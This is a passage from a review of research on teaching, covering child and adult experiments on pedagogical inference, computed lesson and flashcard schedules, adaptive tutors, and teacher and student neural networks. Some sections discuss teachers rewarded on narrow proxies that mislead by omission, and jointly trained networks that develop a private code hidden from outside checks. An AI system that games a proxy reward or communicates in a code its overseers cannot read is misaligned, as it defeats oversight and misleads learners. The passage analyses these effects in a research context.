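Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 students at the University of Louisville with a game that researchers later gave to neural networks. The teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points to help a learner work out where it is. A point inside the rectangle appears as a green circle and a point outside as a red cross. According to the model, two green circles should go in opposite corners, and red crosses just outside the edge, where they rule out the most alternatives.

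Eighteen of the students taught first, and their choices matched the prediction closely. Adjusted for area, 87% of their green points were in the corners of the rectangle and 13% were elsewhere in it. 97% of the red crosses were in the band nearest the edge. A teacher choosing at random would have spread both kinds evenly.

All 73 students then played the learner. They saw two marked points and drew the rectangle they thought was right. The 18 who had taught, and 26 others who had only looked at some rectangles, were told that a teacher had picked the points to help them. The remaining 29 picked two points themselves and found out whether each was inside the rectangle. Given two green points, the two groups told about a teacher drew tight rectangles with the points in the corners, while the students who had picked their own points showed no reliable tendency to do so. The first two groups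 also drew their edges close to the red crosses, and the third group did not.

This inference greatly reduces the number of examples a student needs. A student who knows nothing about where the points came from needs six to be certain of the rectangle: a cross just beyond each side and a circle in each of two opposite corners. A student who can assume that the circles mark corners needs only the two circles.

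The experiment has two limitations. In the learning half, the researchers generated the points from a set of patterns, with no teacher present, so the results show how people interpret examples, not whether teaching made them more accurate. The third group also differed from the others in two ways, because its members heard a different story and chose their own points.

A second experiment separated the effect of the examples from the effect of being told that a teacher chose them. It used "widgets", drawings of a line that was usually of medium length. Twenty-eight students at Berkeley each chose three of 27 widgets to teach somebody what lengths to expect. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line, as the model predicts, whereas random sampling would most often give three medium ones. Another 84 people then saw three widgets and rated how likely other drawings were to be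 widgets too. Some sets came from the teachers and some were random. For each kind, the researchers told some people that a teacher had chosen the widgets and others that the widgets were a random sample. People told that a teacher had chosen them accepted a narrower range of lengths, whichever kind of set they saw.

In the third experiment, 86 students taught or learned how three switches affected each other. Suppose a teacher turns on switch 1 twice, and switches 2 and 3 come on both times. Switch 1 may control both of the others, or it may control 2, which controls 3. A teacher who wanted to convey the chain, though, would have turned on switch 2 to show the second link. Learners who thought a teacher had chosen the demonstrations preferred the arrangement in which switch 1 controls both of the others. This preference was weaker or absent among learners who thought the demonstrations came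 from someone trying to figure out the switches. When students taught, their choices of demonstration pairs correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.97.

Practice at teaching changed how people learned. In the switch experiment, students who had taught first showed all four effects the model predicts for learners, while those who had not taught showed only two. The same happened to a lesser degree with rectangles. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember which examples go with which concepts, and can later recall the answer instead of working it out. If so, even the sensible conventions depend partly on experience, and a new student may miss what a teacher means by an example.

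### One squeak and four functions

In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues tested the inference from the toy example on children with a real toy. They built the toy from coloured pipes and gave it four functions that were not obvious at a glance. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak, a button hidden inside a pipe turned on a light, a small pad played music, and a pair of black tubes contained mirrors that showed the child's face reversed.

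The first experiment involved 85 children aged four to six at a science museum. Twenty-five had a lesson in which the experimenter said, "I'm going to show you how my toy works," and pulled the tube twice to make it squeak. Three other groups had 20 children each. One saw the same lesson, but the experimenter then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. With another group, she pretended that she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. The last group was not shown anything the toy could do. She then told every child to "see if you can figure out how this toy works" and left them to play.

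The researchers measured how long each child played and what share of that time went to the squeaker. They also counted how many different kinds of action each child tried (seven pulls on the tube counted as one kind) and how many of the other three functions the child found.

The second experiment, with 64 children, tested whether a lesson has the same effect on a child who only overhears it. The experimenter taught some children directly. Others watched from about two metres away while she taught another child or their own parent, or while she made the toy squeak for her own amusement. The model predicts that overhearing a lesson meant for another child should have the same effect as being taught directly, because that child probably knows about as much as the one watching. A lesson meant for an adult may not have that effect, because a teacher might show an adult something different.

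| What the child saw | Play time | Kinds of action | Time on squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | | |
| A lesson | 119 s | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| An interrupted lesson | 180 s | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| An "accidental" squeak | 133 s | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 s | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |
| *Second experiment* | | | | |
| A lesson | 70 s | 3.13 | 52% | 0.50 |
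| A lesson to another child | 105 s | 3.94 | 60% | 0.75 |
| A lesson to a parent | 84 s | 5.31 | 37% | 1.31 |
| An adult playing | 125 s | 5.13 | 36% | 1.00 |

In the first experiment, the taught children differed significantly from the other groups combined on every measure. In the second, the children who were given a lesson or watched another child get one differed significantly from the rest on every measure except total play time. Taught children also tried fewer actions in the first minute, so stopping sooner doesn't fully explain why they found less.

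The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison. The children heard the same words and saw the same squeak twice, so a difference in friendliness or attention during the demonstration can't explain why they found more functions afterward. They learned from the excuse that the lesson might be incomplete, so not being shown a second function was no longer evidence that there wasn't one. The overheard lessons are less conclusive because children may have paid more attention to an unfamiliar child than to their own parent, although Bonawitz and colleagues point out that the children learned the squeak equally well in both cases.

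### A teacher scored on the squeak

In Shafto and colleagues' model, the teacher's goal is for the student to believe the whole truth about the toy. Suppose a teacher is instead rewarded according to whether the child can make the toy squeak. A child who believes that the toy only squeaks can do this as well as one who believes that it also lights up, so the teacher has no reason to care which belief the child holds. But the child still assumes that a teacher would have shown any other functions, and so concludes from a true demonstration that the toy does nothing else.

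We can estimate the loss from the results of the first experiment. If every child who saw the squeak could reproduce it, all three groups that saw it would score 100% on a test of the squeak. On a test of all four functions, the taught children would score 43%, those whose lesson was interrupted 58%, and those who saw the accident 55%. A teacher penalized for every sentence will leave out the one that tells the child there may be more. This is answer-shaping with an added harm, because the lesson also discourages the student from finding what the teacher left out. On average, taught children found fewer of the other functions than children who had seen nothing.

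For a toy like this, testing all four functions would give the teacher a reason to demonstrate them all. Bonawitz and colleagues accept that such a lesson might well be worth some lost exploration. But even a teacher who knows all four can't know what else children might discover, and no one can write a test for it in advance. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest waiting to teach until the child has had a chance to investigate.

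Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tried something close to this with 148 preschoolers in Hungary and a new toy, which also had four functions. In one group, the adult demonstrated a function and said, "This is how this toy can be played with!" In another, the children explored until they found a function themselves, and then the adult briefly took the toy away and said the same sentence. Two more groups had the same experiences without the sentence, and a fifth just played with the toy.

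Both groups that heard the sentence spent just over half of their playing time on the function it referred to. Those who had been shown the function tried 4.4 kinds of action on average, those who had found it themselves tried 5.8, and the two groups that did not hear the sentence tried about 6.1. Children taught by demonstration also found fewer functions than those who simply played. So being shown the answer causes at least some of the narrowing in what children try, and a teacher can stress that something is important without implying that there is nothing else to find.

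The evidence for this is mixed. The planned comparison of the functions that the four main groups found narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests. When Zsoldos and Király pooled the groups, children who heard the sentence tried fewer kinds of action. The researchers also replaced ten children in the exploring groups who would not explore or found nothing. A teacher scored on one function would have a reason to avoid letting children explore, since a demonstration would also show the function to children like these.

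### Noticing what a teacher left out

Learners could protect themselves by trusting such a teacher less. Gweon and Asaba (2018) call teaching that is true but misleadingly incomplete a "sin of omission". In an earlier study they describe, six- and seven-year-olds rated a puppet that demonstrated one function of a toy. Children who knew the toy had three more functions rated the puppet lower than children who knew this was its only function. Six-year-olds also explore a new toy more broadly if the person demonstrating it has left things out before.

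Younger children find this harder. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba had children rate one teacher who showed everything and another who did not. Six- and seven-year-olds told the teachers apart whichever they saw first, but four- and five-year-olds did so only if they saw the complete lesson first. The preschoolers in the toy experiments were about the age of this younger group, so many of them may draw the strong conclusion from a lesson before they can reliably recognize a teacher whose lesson doesn't justify it.

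Adults also consider what the teacher knew. Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, in *Not by number alone*, showed 1,024 adults cartoons of a man who discovers some or all of the functions of a four-button device and then demonstrates some or all of those to a woman. Two of the buttons reported the time and the weather, and the others only made it say hello or beep. Participants rated the man higher when he taught more functions and when he taught the useful ones. If he taught two functions, they rated him lower when he knew all four than when he knew only those two.

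Bass and colleagues explain the ratings by running the teaching model backwards. In their version, α represents the teacher's quality, and the observer estimates it from what the teacher knew and chose to show. The model accounts for 96% of the variation in average ratings across the 15 versions of the story, but the researchers fitted two of its settings to those same averages.

This defence requires the observer to know what the teacher left out. The participants had seen every function before the lesson, whereas an ordinary student has only the lesson. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, point out this limit and ask what children do when they cannot check. They had 225 children aged about four to eleven listen to two puppets explain invented words. One puppet said things like "a dibleur is a dibleur", which is true but useless. The other said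 things like "a dibleur is a bird", which might have been false. Children as young as four preferred to learn from the more informative puppet, and switched only when its claims were obviously wrong. In another study, 159 children judged that speakers who gave more information also knew more.

That is a reasonable way to choose among strangers, since nobody can learn from a speaker who only repeats the question. But it offers little protection against a teacher who confidently demonstrates only one of four functions, because the demonstration is still informative and a child who doesn't know about the other three has nothing to compare it with.

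### What people choose to show

When a concept is more complicated than a rectangle, human teachers use contrasting examples to show which features matter, as well as marking the concept's edges. In *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017), 39 people taught four rules about strings of text, such as "exactly five digits", by writing examples that did or did not fit. Many wrote a correct example and then changed it slightly to break the rule, for instance 12345 followed by 1234. The teachers' examples formed about 3.3 groups of similar strings per lesson, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

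The choices could still mislead. Some of the people who later tried to guess the five-digit rule thought the digits had to be in increasing order, a natural conclusion if a teacher chooses 12345. Ouyang and Frank also compared two programs on the same lessons, one that treated the examples as random and one that assumed a helpful teacher. The second was generally more accurate, with 0.80 against 0.25 in one case. However, each program had only three candidate rules, and with α at 1 the two performed about equally.

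In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 151 teachers were told they could earn up to a dollar extra depending on how well later participants learned from them. Each teacher saw three short patterns of beads in two colours and had to convey them with a single necklace of ten beads. A learner then named the three patterns and made two new necklaces that contained them all. Making the new necklaces was a small test of transfer, since learners could not reuse the teacher's necklace.

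The Bayesian teacher model tends to choose necklaces that few other sets of patterns could have produced. Suppose the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, with the colours written as 0 and 1. The necklace 0000000111 could also have come from 13 wrong sets of patterns, and 0001100011 from 46, so the model is more likely to choose the first. Human teachers also preferred necklaces like the first to more complicated ones, but theirs were even simpler. They tended to lay out the patterns one after another from the left. To teach 00, 100 and 101, they were likely to make 0010010100, which a learner can read off in order, while the model was more likely to choose 1000000101. Although nobody had told them to do this, the teachers seem to have expected learners to read a necklace like a line of text. Adding that expectation to the model made it match their choices better.

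Ham and colleagues then gave 295 learners a mixture of necklaces made by people, necklaces the Bayesian model chose as the best examples for an idealized student, and random ones that contained the right patterns, without telling them which were which. Learners named the most patterns after seeing a human teacher's necklace, fewer after the model's, and fewest after a random one. On average, they named only about one of the three patterns. When they made new necklaces, the human examples again helped, but the model's were not significantly better than random.

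## Lessons computed from a model of the human learner

The best lesson for an idealized student may not be the best one for real people, as Ham and colleagues found in their work with necklaces. One precaution is to first fit the student model to data on human learners. *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (Patil, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) did this for a very simple skill, sorting lines into two groups by length. Its program chose 20 example lines to minimize the errors people would later make on 60 test lines.

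Each line had a length between 0 and 1. Lines above 0.5 mostly belonged to the "long" group and lines below it mostly to the "short" group, but lines near the middle could belong to either. Someone who always chose the likelier group would still be wrong 21.6% of the time, the lowest possible error rate. Some real judgments are uncertain in the same way. For example, two mammograms can look alike when only one of the patients has cancer.

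### A student with a limited memory

The student model assumes that people learn a category by storing examples of it and not by forming a rule. Psychologists call this an exemplar model. A learner who sees a new line compares it with the stored ones and tends to choose the group that resembles it more in total. In the version that Patil and colleagues used, a stored line at distance d from the new one has a similarity of e^(−cd), and the student answers "long" with probability

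> P(long) = (b + S_long)^γ / [(b + S_long)^γ + (b + S_short)^γ]

S_long is the new line's total similarity to the stored long lines, and S_short is its total similarity to the stored short ones. The number c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and b stands for irrelevant memories, which add the same amount to both sides.

The exponent γ (gamma) represents the capacity of memory. It comes from a related model in which a person recalls stored examples one at a time, counts each as a vote for its group, and answers once one group is far enough ahead. When γ is low, a small lead is enough, so the person can answer wrongly if the first examples recalled are from the wrong group. When γ is high, the person recalls so many examples that even a slight difference in similarity almost always decides the answer.

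Patil and colleagues fitted the three numbers to data from Giguère and Love's earlier experiment on category learning, and got b = 5.07, c = 2.96 and γ = 4.80. They also made a second student with a nearly unlimited memory by multiplying γ by ten.

### What the program chose to show

The program then solved the nested problem from the start of this subject, with the lesson fixed at 20 examples. For any set of 20 lines, the formula gives the student's chance of error on each test line, and the program searched for the set with the lowest average chance of error. To keep the search manageable, the researchers fixed the labels in advance, calling every example above 0.5 "long" and every example below it "short".

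For the student with a limited memory, the best set was two tight clumps of lines far from the boundary, which the researchers called Clump-Far. Ten lines had lengths between 0.119 and 0.135, and the other ten had lengths between 0.865 and 0.881. The set contains only clear cases, with no lines of medium length.

If the student has a nearly unlimited memory, any set balanced around 0.5 puts the student's dividing line in the right place, so many sets tie for best. The researchers picked two of them. Clump-Near had lines clumped close to the boundary, at about 0.435 and 0.565, while Spread had lines spaced evenly from the middle outward. They also drew random sets, in which the labels followed the true probabilities, so a line of middling length might be labeled "short" one time and "long" another.

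A clearly long test line, of length 0.9, shows why the limited student needs distant examples. After Clump-Far, the line's total similarity is 9.1 to the long examples and 1.0 to the short ones, so the formula gives the limited student a 98% chance of answering "long". After Clump-Near, all the examples are some distance from the line, and the totals are 3.7 and 2.5. The limited student then answers "long" only 67% of the time. The student with the larger memory still answers "long" 99.9% of the time, because it can use the small difference between the totals.

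| Training set | Predicted error, limited memory | Predicted error, nearly unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Clump-Far | 0.245 | 0.216 |
| Spread | 0.261 | 0.216 |
| Clump-Near | 0.397 | 0.216 |
| Random (average) | 0.332 | 0.262 |

Psychologists call it idealization when a teacher leaves out ambiguous examples or tidies up their labels. Giguère and Love had already found that idealization helps people learn, although the experimenters chose their idealized sets by intuition. Machine learning practitioners usually do the opposite and train on examples that represent the test.

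### Six hundred people sort lines

Patil and colleagues recruited 600 people online and randomly assigned each to one of the four kinds of set. In each of 20 trials, a line appeared on the screen, the participant pressed a key for one group or the other, and the screen showed "Correct" or "Wrong". Each participant then sorted the 60 test lines without feedback.

People who learned from Clump-Far did better on the test than people who learned from random examples. People who learned from Clump-Near did worse, even though their set was optimal for a student with nearly unlimited memory. Eyesight doesn't explain this, since 97% of participants could tell which of the two Clump-Near lengths was longer when they saw them side by side. The limited-memory model had predicted that Clump-Near would be the worst of the four kinds of set, while the model with nearly unlimited memory had predicted that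 random sets would be the worst.

Spread, which was also optimal for a nearly unlimited memory, did as well as Clump-Far. This result is compatible with the limited-memory model, which had predicted only a small difference between them, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer the exact set that the program computed. The model was also weak at predicting each person's error. Each person in the random group saw a different set of lines, and the model's predicted error for a set correlated at only 0.27 with the person's actual error, which accounts for about 7% of the variation.

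In the published reviews of *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, two of the three reviewers objected to its comparisons. One called a random teacher "a pretty low bar" and thought the improvement over it was small. The other argued that fixing the labels had built in part of the idealization, and that the researchers lacked the comparisons needed to call idealization the best strategy for people. The researchers replied that they had set out to compare the same model at two capacities, and that the program had moved the examples away from the boundary without being programmed to.

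The results answer part of this objection. Clump-Far, Spread and Clump-Near all had tidy labels and differed only in where the lines were, so Clump-Near's poor results show that placement matters and tidy labels alone are not enough. But the random sets differed from Clump-Far in both placement and labels. Without a group that saw, say, evenly spaced lines with mixed labels, we can't tell how much of the advantage over random examples came from placement and how much from labels. The reviewers also pointed out that the study used only one set of test probabilities and ignored the order of the examples, although people tend to remember recent ones best.

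### What a right answer leaves out

The test recorded which key people pressed, and nobody asked how sure they were. This matters because the program had no reason to produce a student who knows which cases are doubtful. Suppose a test line belongs to the long group 60% of the time, and the student answers "long" with probability q. The chance of an error is

> 0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × q = 0.6 − 0.2q

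When a line has a 60% chance of belonging to the "long" group, the student's error rate is lowest if q, the probability of answering "long", is 1. A student who always answers "long" is wrong on 40% of such lines, while one whose answers match the true odds is wrong on 48%. Always choosing the more likely group is the right policy for someone who has to choose. But the teacher gets the same reward whether the student thinks the line is certainly long or knows that it is a close call and picks "long" anyway.

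People who saw random examples could also notice that lines of similar length sometimes got different labels. The computed sets gave perfectly consistent feedback, so people who saw one could reasonably conclude that every line had one right answer. This does no harm with lines on a screen, but a radiologist who can't tell a clear image from an unclear one may not know when to order another test. If the test had also scored people's confidence, including some ambiguous lines could have improved the program's results.

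### Scheduling practice for people who forget

The line-sorting program chose a whole set of examples before the lesson began. A teacher of vocabulary has to decide what to show next while the student is forgetting what came before. Hunziker, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner*, computed that decision from a model in which memories have a half-life:

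> chance of recall = 2^(−t/h), where h = 2^(a × right answers + b × wrong answers + c)

Here t is the number of cards since the learner last saw this one, and h is the half-life, the number of cards after which the chance of recall falls to one half. For German words the researchers set a = 6, b = 2 and c = 0. After one wrong answer, followed by the correction, the half-life is 4 cards. If the first answer is right, the half-life is 64 cards, and the learner still has a 65% chance of recalling the word 40 cards later.

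Before each card, the program calculates how much showing each word would raise the learner's expected recall, averaged over all the words and the whole session. It then shows the word with the largest gain. The program looks only one card ahead because finding the best complete sequence is NP-hard. In a small simulation with three words, it began with the easy ones, moved on once the learner was likely to retain them, and returned to earlier words toward the end. The best possible sequence followed a similar pattern.

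Eighty people then studied 15 German words each, and 320 people learned to name 15 animals from pictures. In a session of about 25 minutes, everyone took a quiz, saw 40 flashcards, and took the quiz again. The program followed the computed schedule for some people. For others, it always showed the card they were least likely to remember, went through the cards in a fixed rotation, or chose cards at random. The table gives the average increase in the share of correct answers.

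| Schedule | German words | All animals | Common animals | Rare animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed | 0.572 | 0.475 | 0.143 | 0.766 |
| Least likely to be remembered | 0.487 | 0.411 | 0.118 | 0.668 |
| Fixed rotation | 0.462 | 0.390 | 0.150 | 0.601 |
| Random | 0.467 | 0.251 | 0.086 | 0.396 |

The computed schedule helped most with rare species such as the axolotl and the coelacanth. It made little difference for common animals, most of which people could already name. For German words, its lead over showing the least likely card was not statistically significant. The significance tests also overstated the strength of the evidence, because they treated each person's 15 answers as independent. The German study had only 20 people per schedule, so a few good learners could have produced much of the difference.

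The final quiz came right after the flashcards and used the same items. Hunziker and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is better suited to weeks or months of study than to 25 minutes, so the experiment tested the model over a period too short for much forgetting. It still shows that a student model can be useful without being exact. The researchers chose plausible half-lives instead of fitting them to their participants, and simulations suggested that the schedule would work reasonably well even if those values were somewhat wrong.

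### Half a century of computed sequences

Computed schedules for vocabulary are much older than modern machine learning. In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson taught people German words using a model in which each word was unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. His program chose the word most likely to become permanently learned if the student practised it next. On a delayed test, students who followed the program did 108% better than students who practised in a random order, while students who chose their own words did 53% better.

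*Where's The Reward?*, a review by Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill, covers fifty years of such experiments. Each used student data to compute a teaching sequence, then tried it on real learners. In an early version of the review, the computed sequence was significantly better than the alternative in 14 of 27 experiments, and nine found no significant difference. The search eventually found 41 experiments, and in 21 of them at least one computed sequence beat every alternative, usually on a final test or in the time students took to master the material.

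The success rate depended heavily on what the program had to arrange. For pairs such as foreign words and their translations, computed sequences beat all the alternatives in 11 of 14 experiments. When the program chose between activities, for example between a worked solution and a problem to solve, they did so in four of ten experiments and helped only the weaker students in another four. When the program had to order topics that build on one another, as in school mathematics, no computed sequence beat all the alternatives in any experiment.

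One explanation is that psychologists know a good deal about how people forget separate facts, so the student models for vocabulary started from sound theory. Nobody has an equally good account of how learning one mathematical topic changes a student's ability to learn the next, so researchers had to estimate this from data. These relationships are complicated, and a typical data set may be far too small to estimate them well.

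Weak comparisons also make the programs look better than they are. Of the 24 experiments that found a benefit for all students or for some, 17 tested the computed sequence only against random orders or against other computed sequences with no record of success. About a third of the experiments that found no benefit used comparisons that weak. Only three of the 15 classroom experiments found a computed sequence significantly better for students as a whole.

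### A fractions tutor that succeeded only in simulation

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill began the review because two of their own experiments had failed. Their computer tutor had activities on naming, comparing and adding fractions. They first collected data from more than a thousand pupils who worked through the activities in a partly random order. They built a student model from these data and used it to compute a sequence of activities that adapted to each pupil's answers.

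Before trying the sequence on children, they simulated it on the same student model. The model predicted an average of 9.1 points out of 16 on the final test, against 5.9 for a fixed curriculum that covered the topics in turn and then returned to them. In the classroom, children averaged 4.9 with the computed sequence and 5.5 with the fixed curriculum. This difference was not significant, but the predicted gain of more than three points was clearly absent.

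No student model is accurate for every possible teaching sequence, and any model will overestimate students' scores for some of them. A program that searches for the highest predicted score will tend to pick one of those sequences. Testing the sequence on the same model repeats the overestimate.

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, therefore proposed trying each teaching sequence on several student models that make different assumptions. They applied two other models to the fractions data. Bayesian knowledge tracing treats each skill as either learned or not, and estimates from a pupil's answers the probability that the pupil has learned it through practice. Deep knowledge tracing uses a neural network to predict the next answer from all the earlier ones.

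| Student | Score with fixed curriculum (of 16) | Score with computed sequence (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| The model that produced the sequence | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Real pupils | 5.5 | 4.9 |

The disagreement among the models would have been a useful warning, but the researchers could not have used it to decide which model to believe. None of the three predicted both real scores well.

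For the second experiment, the researchers looked for a sequence that several models predicted would work well. They chose a simple one that gave pupils the quickest problems first and skipped any problem whose skills a pupil had probably mastered. Most of the models predicted an improvement of at least one point over the fixed curriculum. Among 220 pupils aged about nine to eleven, the average score was 7.97 with the new sequence and 8.12 with the curriculum.

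This time the researchers could identify a likely cause. Their models used problem times from earlier data, in which pupils had usually reached the "quick" problems after a lot of practice. Pupils who met the same problems at the start of the course took much longer. Every model shared this assumption about time, so their agreement did not guard against the error. The new pupils also differed from those in the earlier data, and the models predicted a much smaller benefit for pupils from one school district.

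A computer model of a learner can also reproduce the effects of practice order in a fractions lesson. *Model Human Learners* (2025) uses data from 79 students who solved 24 addition and 24 multiplication problems in a different tutor. Some students finished one kind of problem before starting the other (blocked practice), while others had the two kinds mixed together. In the original experiment, by Patel, Liu and Koedinger, the blocked group did better during the lesson, but the mixed group did better on the test afterwards. The model solved the problems in the tutor as a student would. According to the *CogSci25 Model Human Learner Poster* (2025), it reproduced both effects without any data on how people had performed.

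This is more encouraging than the fractions-tutor experiments, though it is an easier test. The human result was already published, and the model had to compare two existing lessons, whereas an optimizer searches through thousands of new ones for the highest prediction. Because of the reversal, a teacher rewarded for the share of correct answers during practice should choose blocked practice, while one rewarded for the score on the later test should mix the problems.

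Even the later test was narrow. It had eight problems in the same tutor, which accepted only one way of adding fractions with different denominators. The tutor would have marked a student wrong for finding a common denominator by another correct method.

### Rewards from real students' scores

A teacher can learn directly from real students' results without a student model to predict them, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose a tutor chooses between a worked example and a problem 20 times in a course, and researchers have records from students for whom each choice was made by coin toss. The researchers can judge a new sequence from those records alone only if some of the students happened to receive it. As Doroudi points out, each student's chance of this is 1 in 2^20, so they would need more than a million students. With 50 decisions, they would need far more students than there are people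 in the world.

Some projects have worked with fewer decisions or broader measures of success. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014) used a statistical method of this kind to choose a sequence for a fractions game, then tested it on 2,000 real students. The sequence raised achievement by 32% compared with a random order and one designed by an expert, but the measure of achievement was based on how many levels students completed. A student may complete more levels by learning more about fractions or by enjoying the game enough to keep playing.

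*Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* (Bassen et al., 2020) describes a program that came closer to being rewarded for learning itself. The program assigned activities to working adults in an online linear algebra course. It started without data from earlier students or a list of the skills each activity taught. According to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, the reward was based on the difference between a student's test scores before and after the course.

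Bassen and colleagues report that the program compared favourably with two other ways of assigning activities on learning gains, number of assignments and dropout rate taken together. That is a sensible way to judge a course, since saving students' time is useful, but it is weaker evidence that students learned more. Dropout matters to the comparison because students who leave take no final test, so a program judged only on the gains of those who finish could improve its average by driving away struggling students.

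### When teacher and student see the material differently

So far, the teacher and student have agreed on which examples are similar. Both see a line of length 0.9 as close to one of 0.87. But a bird expert may group birds by beak shape while a beginner groups them by colour, and an example that is typical for the expert may look odd to the beginner. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) call the match between how the teacher and student judge similarity "representational alignment". In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, they tested how much it matters compared with the teacher's accuracy.

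To illustrate their idea, suppose there are six items in a row, with 1, 2 and 3 in group A and 4, 5 and 6 in group B. The teacher names the group of one typical item from each, and the student gives every other item the label of the nearer example. A teacher who knows which group every item belongs to shows that 2 is in A and 5 is in B. A student who sees the items in the same order then labels the other four correctly.

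Now suppose items 2 and 6 change places in the student's row, so that it runs 1, 6, 3, 4, 5, 2. The same two examples, both true, sit side by side at the right-hand end. The other four items are all nearer to 5 than to 2, so the student puts them in group B and gets only two of them right.

A less knowledgeable teacher can do better. Suppose it sees the items in the student's original order, from 1 to 6, but wrongly believes that 6 is in A and 1 is in B. The most central items in its two groups are then 3 and 4, which it labels correctly. A student who sees the same order and hears that 3 is in A and 4 is in B labels the other four correctly, including 1 and 6. The teacher's mistakes do no harm here because it never passes them on.

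In simulations on larger grids, Sucholutsky and colleagues again found that students could learn more from an error-prone teacher who saw the grid as they did than from a more accurate one who saw it differently. The researchers then had machines teach 480 people. Each participant saw a grid of items, some of them stick-figure dinosaurs whose features changed gradually across the grid. The machine labelled one item from each category, and the participant labelled the rest.

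People generally did better when the machine's arrangement was closer to their own. A teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 produced about the same accuracy as one that was wrong about 40% of the items but had an alignment of 0.8. The better match compensated for the errors, a more modest result than in the simulations.

There are reasons for caution about the exact trade-off. The researchers varied the teacher's error rate in their analysis, after the experiment. Participants also had no indication of how reliable the teacher was and only one lesson to find out. By contrast, a student who caught a teacher making mistakes might stop trusting the correct examples too. The pattern was less clear when each category occupied a column of the grid instead of a quarter. Some participants then filled in the grid with regular tilings, although the student model predicted that they would copy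 the nearest label.

In further simulations, the teacher knew how each student saw the grid and chose the examples that would give the class the highest average score. With only one student, the score was as high as with a perfectly aligned teacher. Larger classes had lower averages because the teacher had to show everyone the same examples, and no set suited every student. The average fell quickly as the class grew, then levelled off.

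## Teacher and student networks that develop a private code

In the lessons computed for people, the student's way of learning was fixed and the teacher had to adapt to it. When the student is a neural network, a designer can also train the two together, so that each adapts to the other. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) compared joint training with training the student first and then the teacher. It used small networks and simple concepts, which makes it easy to see how a code arises and what prevents it.

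### Two ways to train the pair

A lesson works the same way in both procedures. The teacher network receives the true concept and the student's latest guess, and produces an example. The student network combines this example with the earlier ones and guesses again. The loss depends on the student's last guess.

In joint training, the computer draws a batch of concepts, runs a lesson on each, and adjusts both networks to reduce the loss. It repeats this until the loss stops falling. In sequential training, the student first learns alone from random examples of each concept, such as random points inside a rectangle. The researchers then freeze the student and train only the teacher, which has to find the examples that work best on that student.

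Rectangles show why joint training permits almost any code. A rectangle is defined by four numbers, the positions of its left, bottom, right and top edges, and two points also have four coordinates. Suppose the rectangle runs from 1 to 5 across and from 2 to 6 upward. A sensible teacher would mark the corners (1, 2) and (5, 6). But the teacher could also learn to list the four numbers backwards with their signs changed, marking (−6, −5) and (−2, −1). Neither point is in the rectangle, but a student trained to reverse the scheme recovers all four edges, so the loss is zero. Endless other schemes work equally well, and the loss does not favor marking the corners.

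A student trained alone on points inside rectangles learns to guess only rectangles that contain every point it has seen. If the teacher marks a point outside the rectangle, such as (−6, −5), this student guesses wrongly and the teacher's loss goes up. So the teacher learns to mark only points inside the rectangle, though no rule requires it to, and the most informative of these are opposite corners. This is one round of the calculation in Shafto and colleagues' model of human teaching, which also starts from random examples.

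### What the teachers chose to show

Milli and colleagues tried both procedures on four kinds of concept. The student first trained on random examples, ten for each rectangle and five for each concept of the other kinds. The teacher then had to convey the concept with two examples. For each task, they decided in advance what an intuitive pair of examples would be and checked how closely the teachers matched it.

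| Concept | Intuitive pair of examples | Student trained first, then frozen | Random examples | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rectangle | Two opposite corners | Closest to the corners | Farther away | Farther away |
| Lines that cluster around two lengths | One line of each length | Closest to the two lengths | Farther away | Farther away |
| Pictures with certain features, such as "red" | Two pictures with nothing else in common | 87% | 36% | 0% |
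| A category in a tree, such as "ape" | Two animals whose smallest shared category is the target | 100% | More often than joint training | At most 20% |

To teach "red", for example, one teacher showed a large red square without a border and then a small red circle with one. The student could rule out size, shape and border because the two pictures differed in all three.

Joint training did worse than chance on this measure, probably because the random examples always belonged to the concept, while the teacher could pick any picture. The pictures varied in size, colour, shape and border, which allows 36 kinds of picture and 1,296 ordered pairs. The task had only 107 possible concepts, so there were more than enough pairs for the networks to assign an arbitrary one to each concept.

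The student's score would not have revealed the problem, because on rectangles both procedures produced students that could find the right answer from two examples. As with the coin trick, testing the same student on new items would not expose the code, but testing a student that had not trained with the teacher would.

Milli and colleagues trained the student on ordinary examples before letting both networks adapt, but the teacher's examples were no easier to interpret than those from joint training alone. They report this only in a footnote, without figures, but the result is plausible. Once both networks can change, nothing in the loss keeps the examples tied to their ordinary meaning. Interpretability seems to depend on freezing the student. Further rounds of sequential training, with each network adapting in turn, didn't make the examples clearer than a single round did.

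### Trying the examples on people

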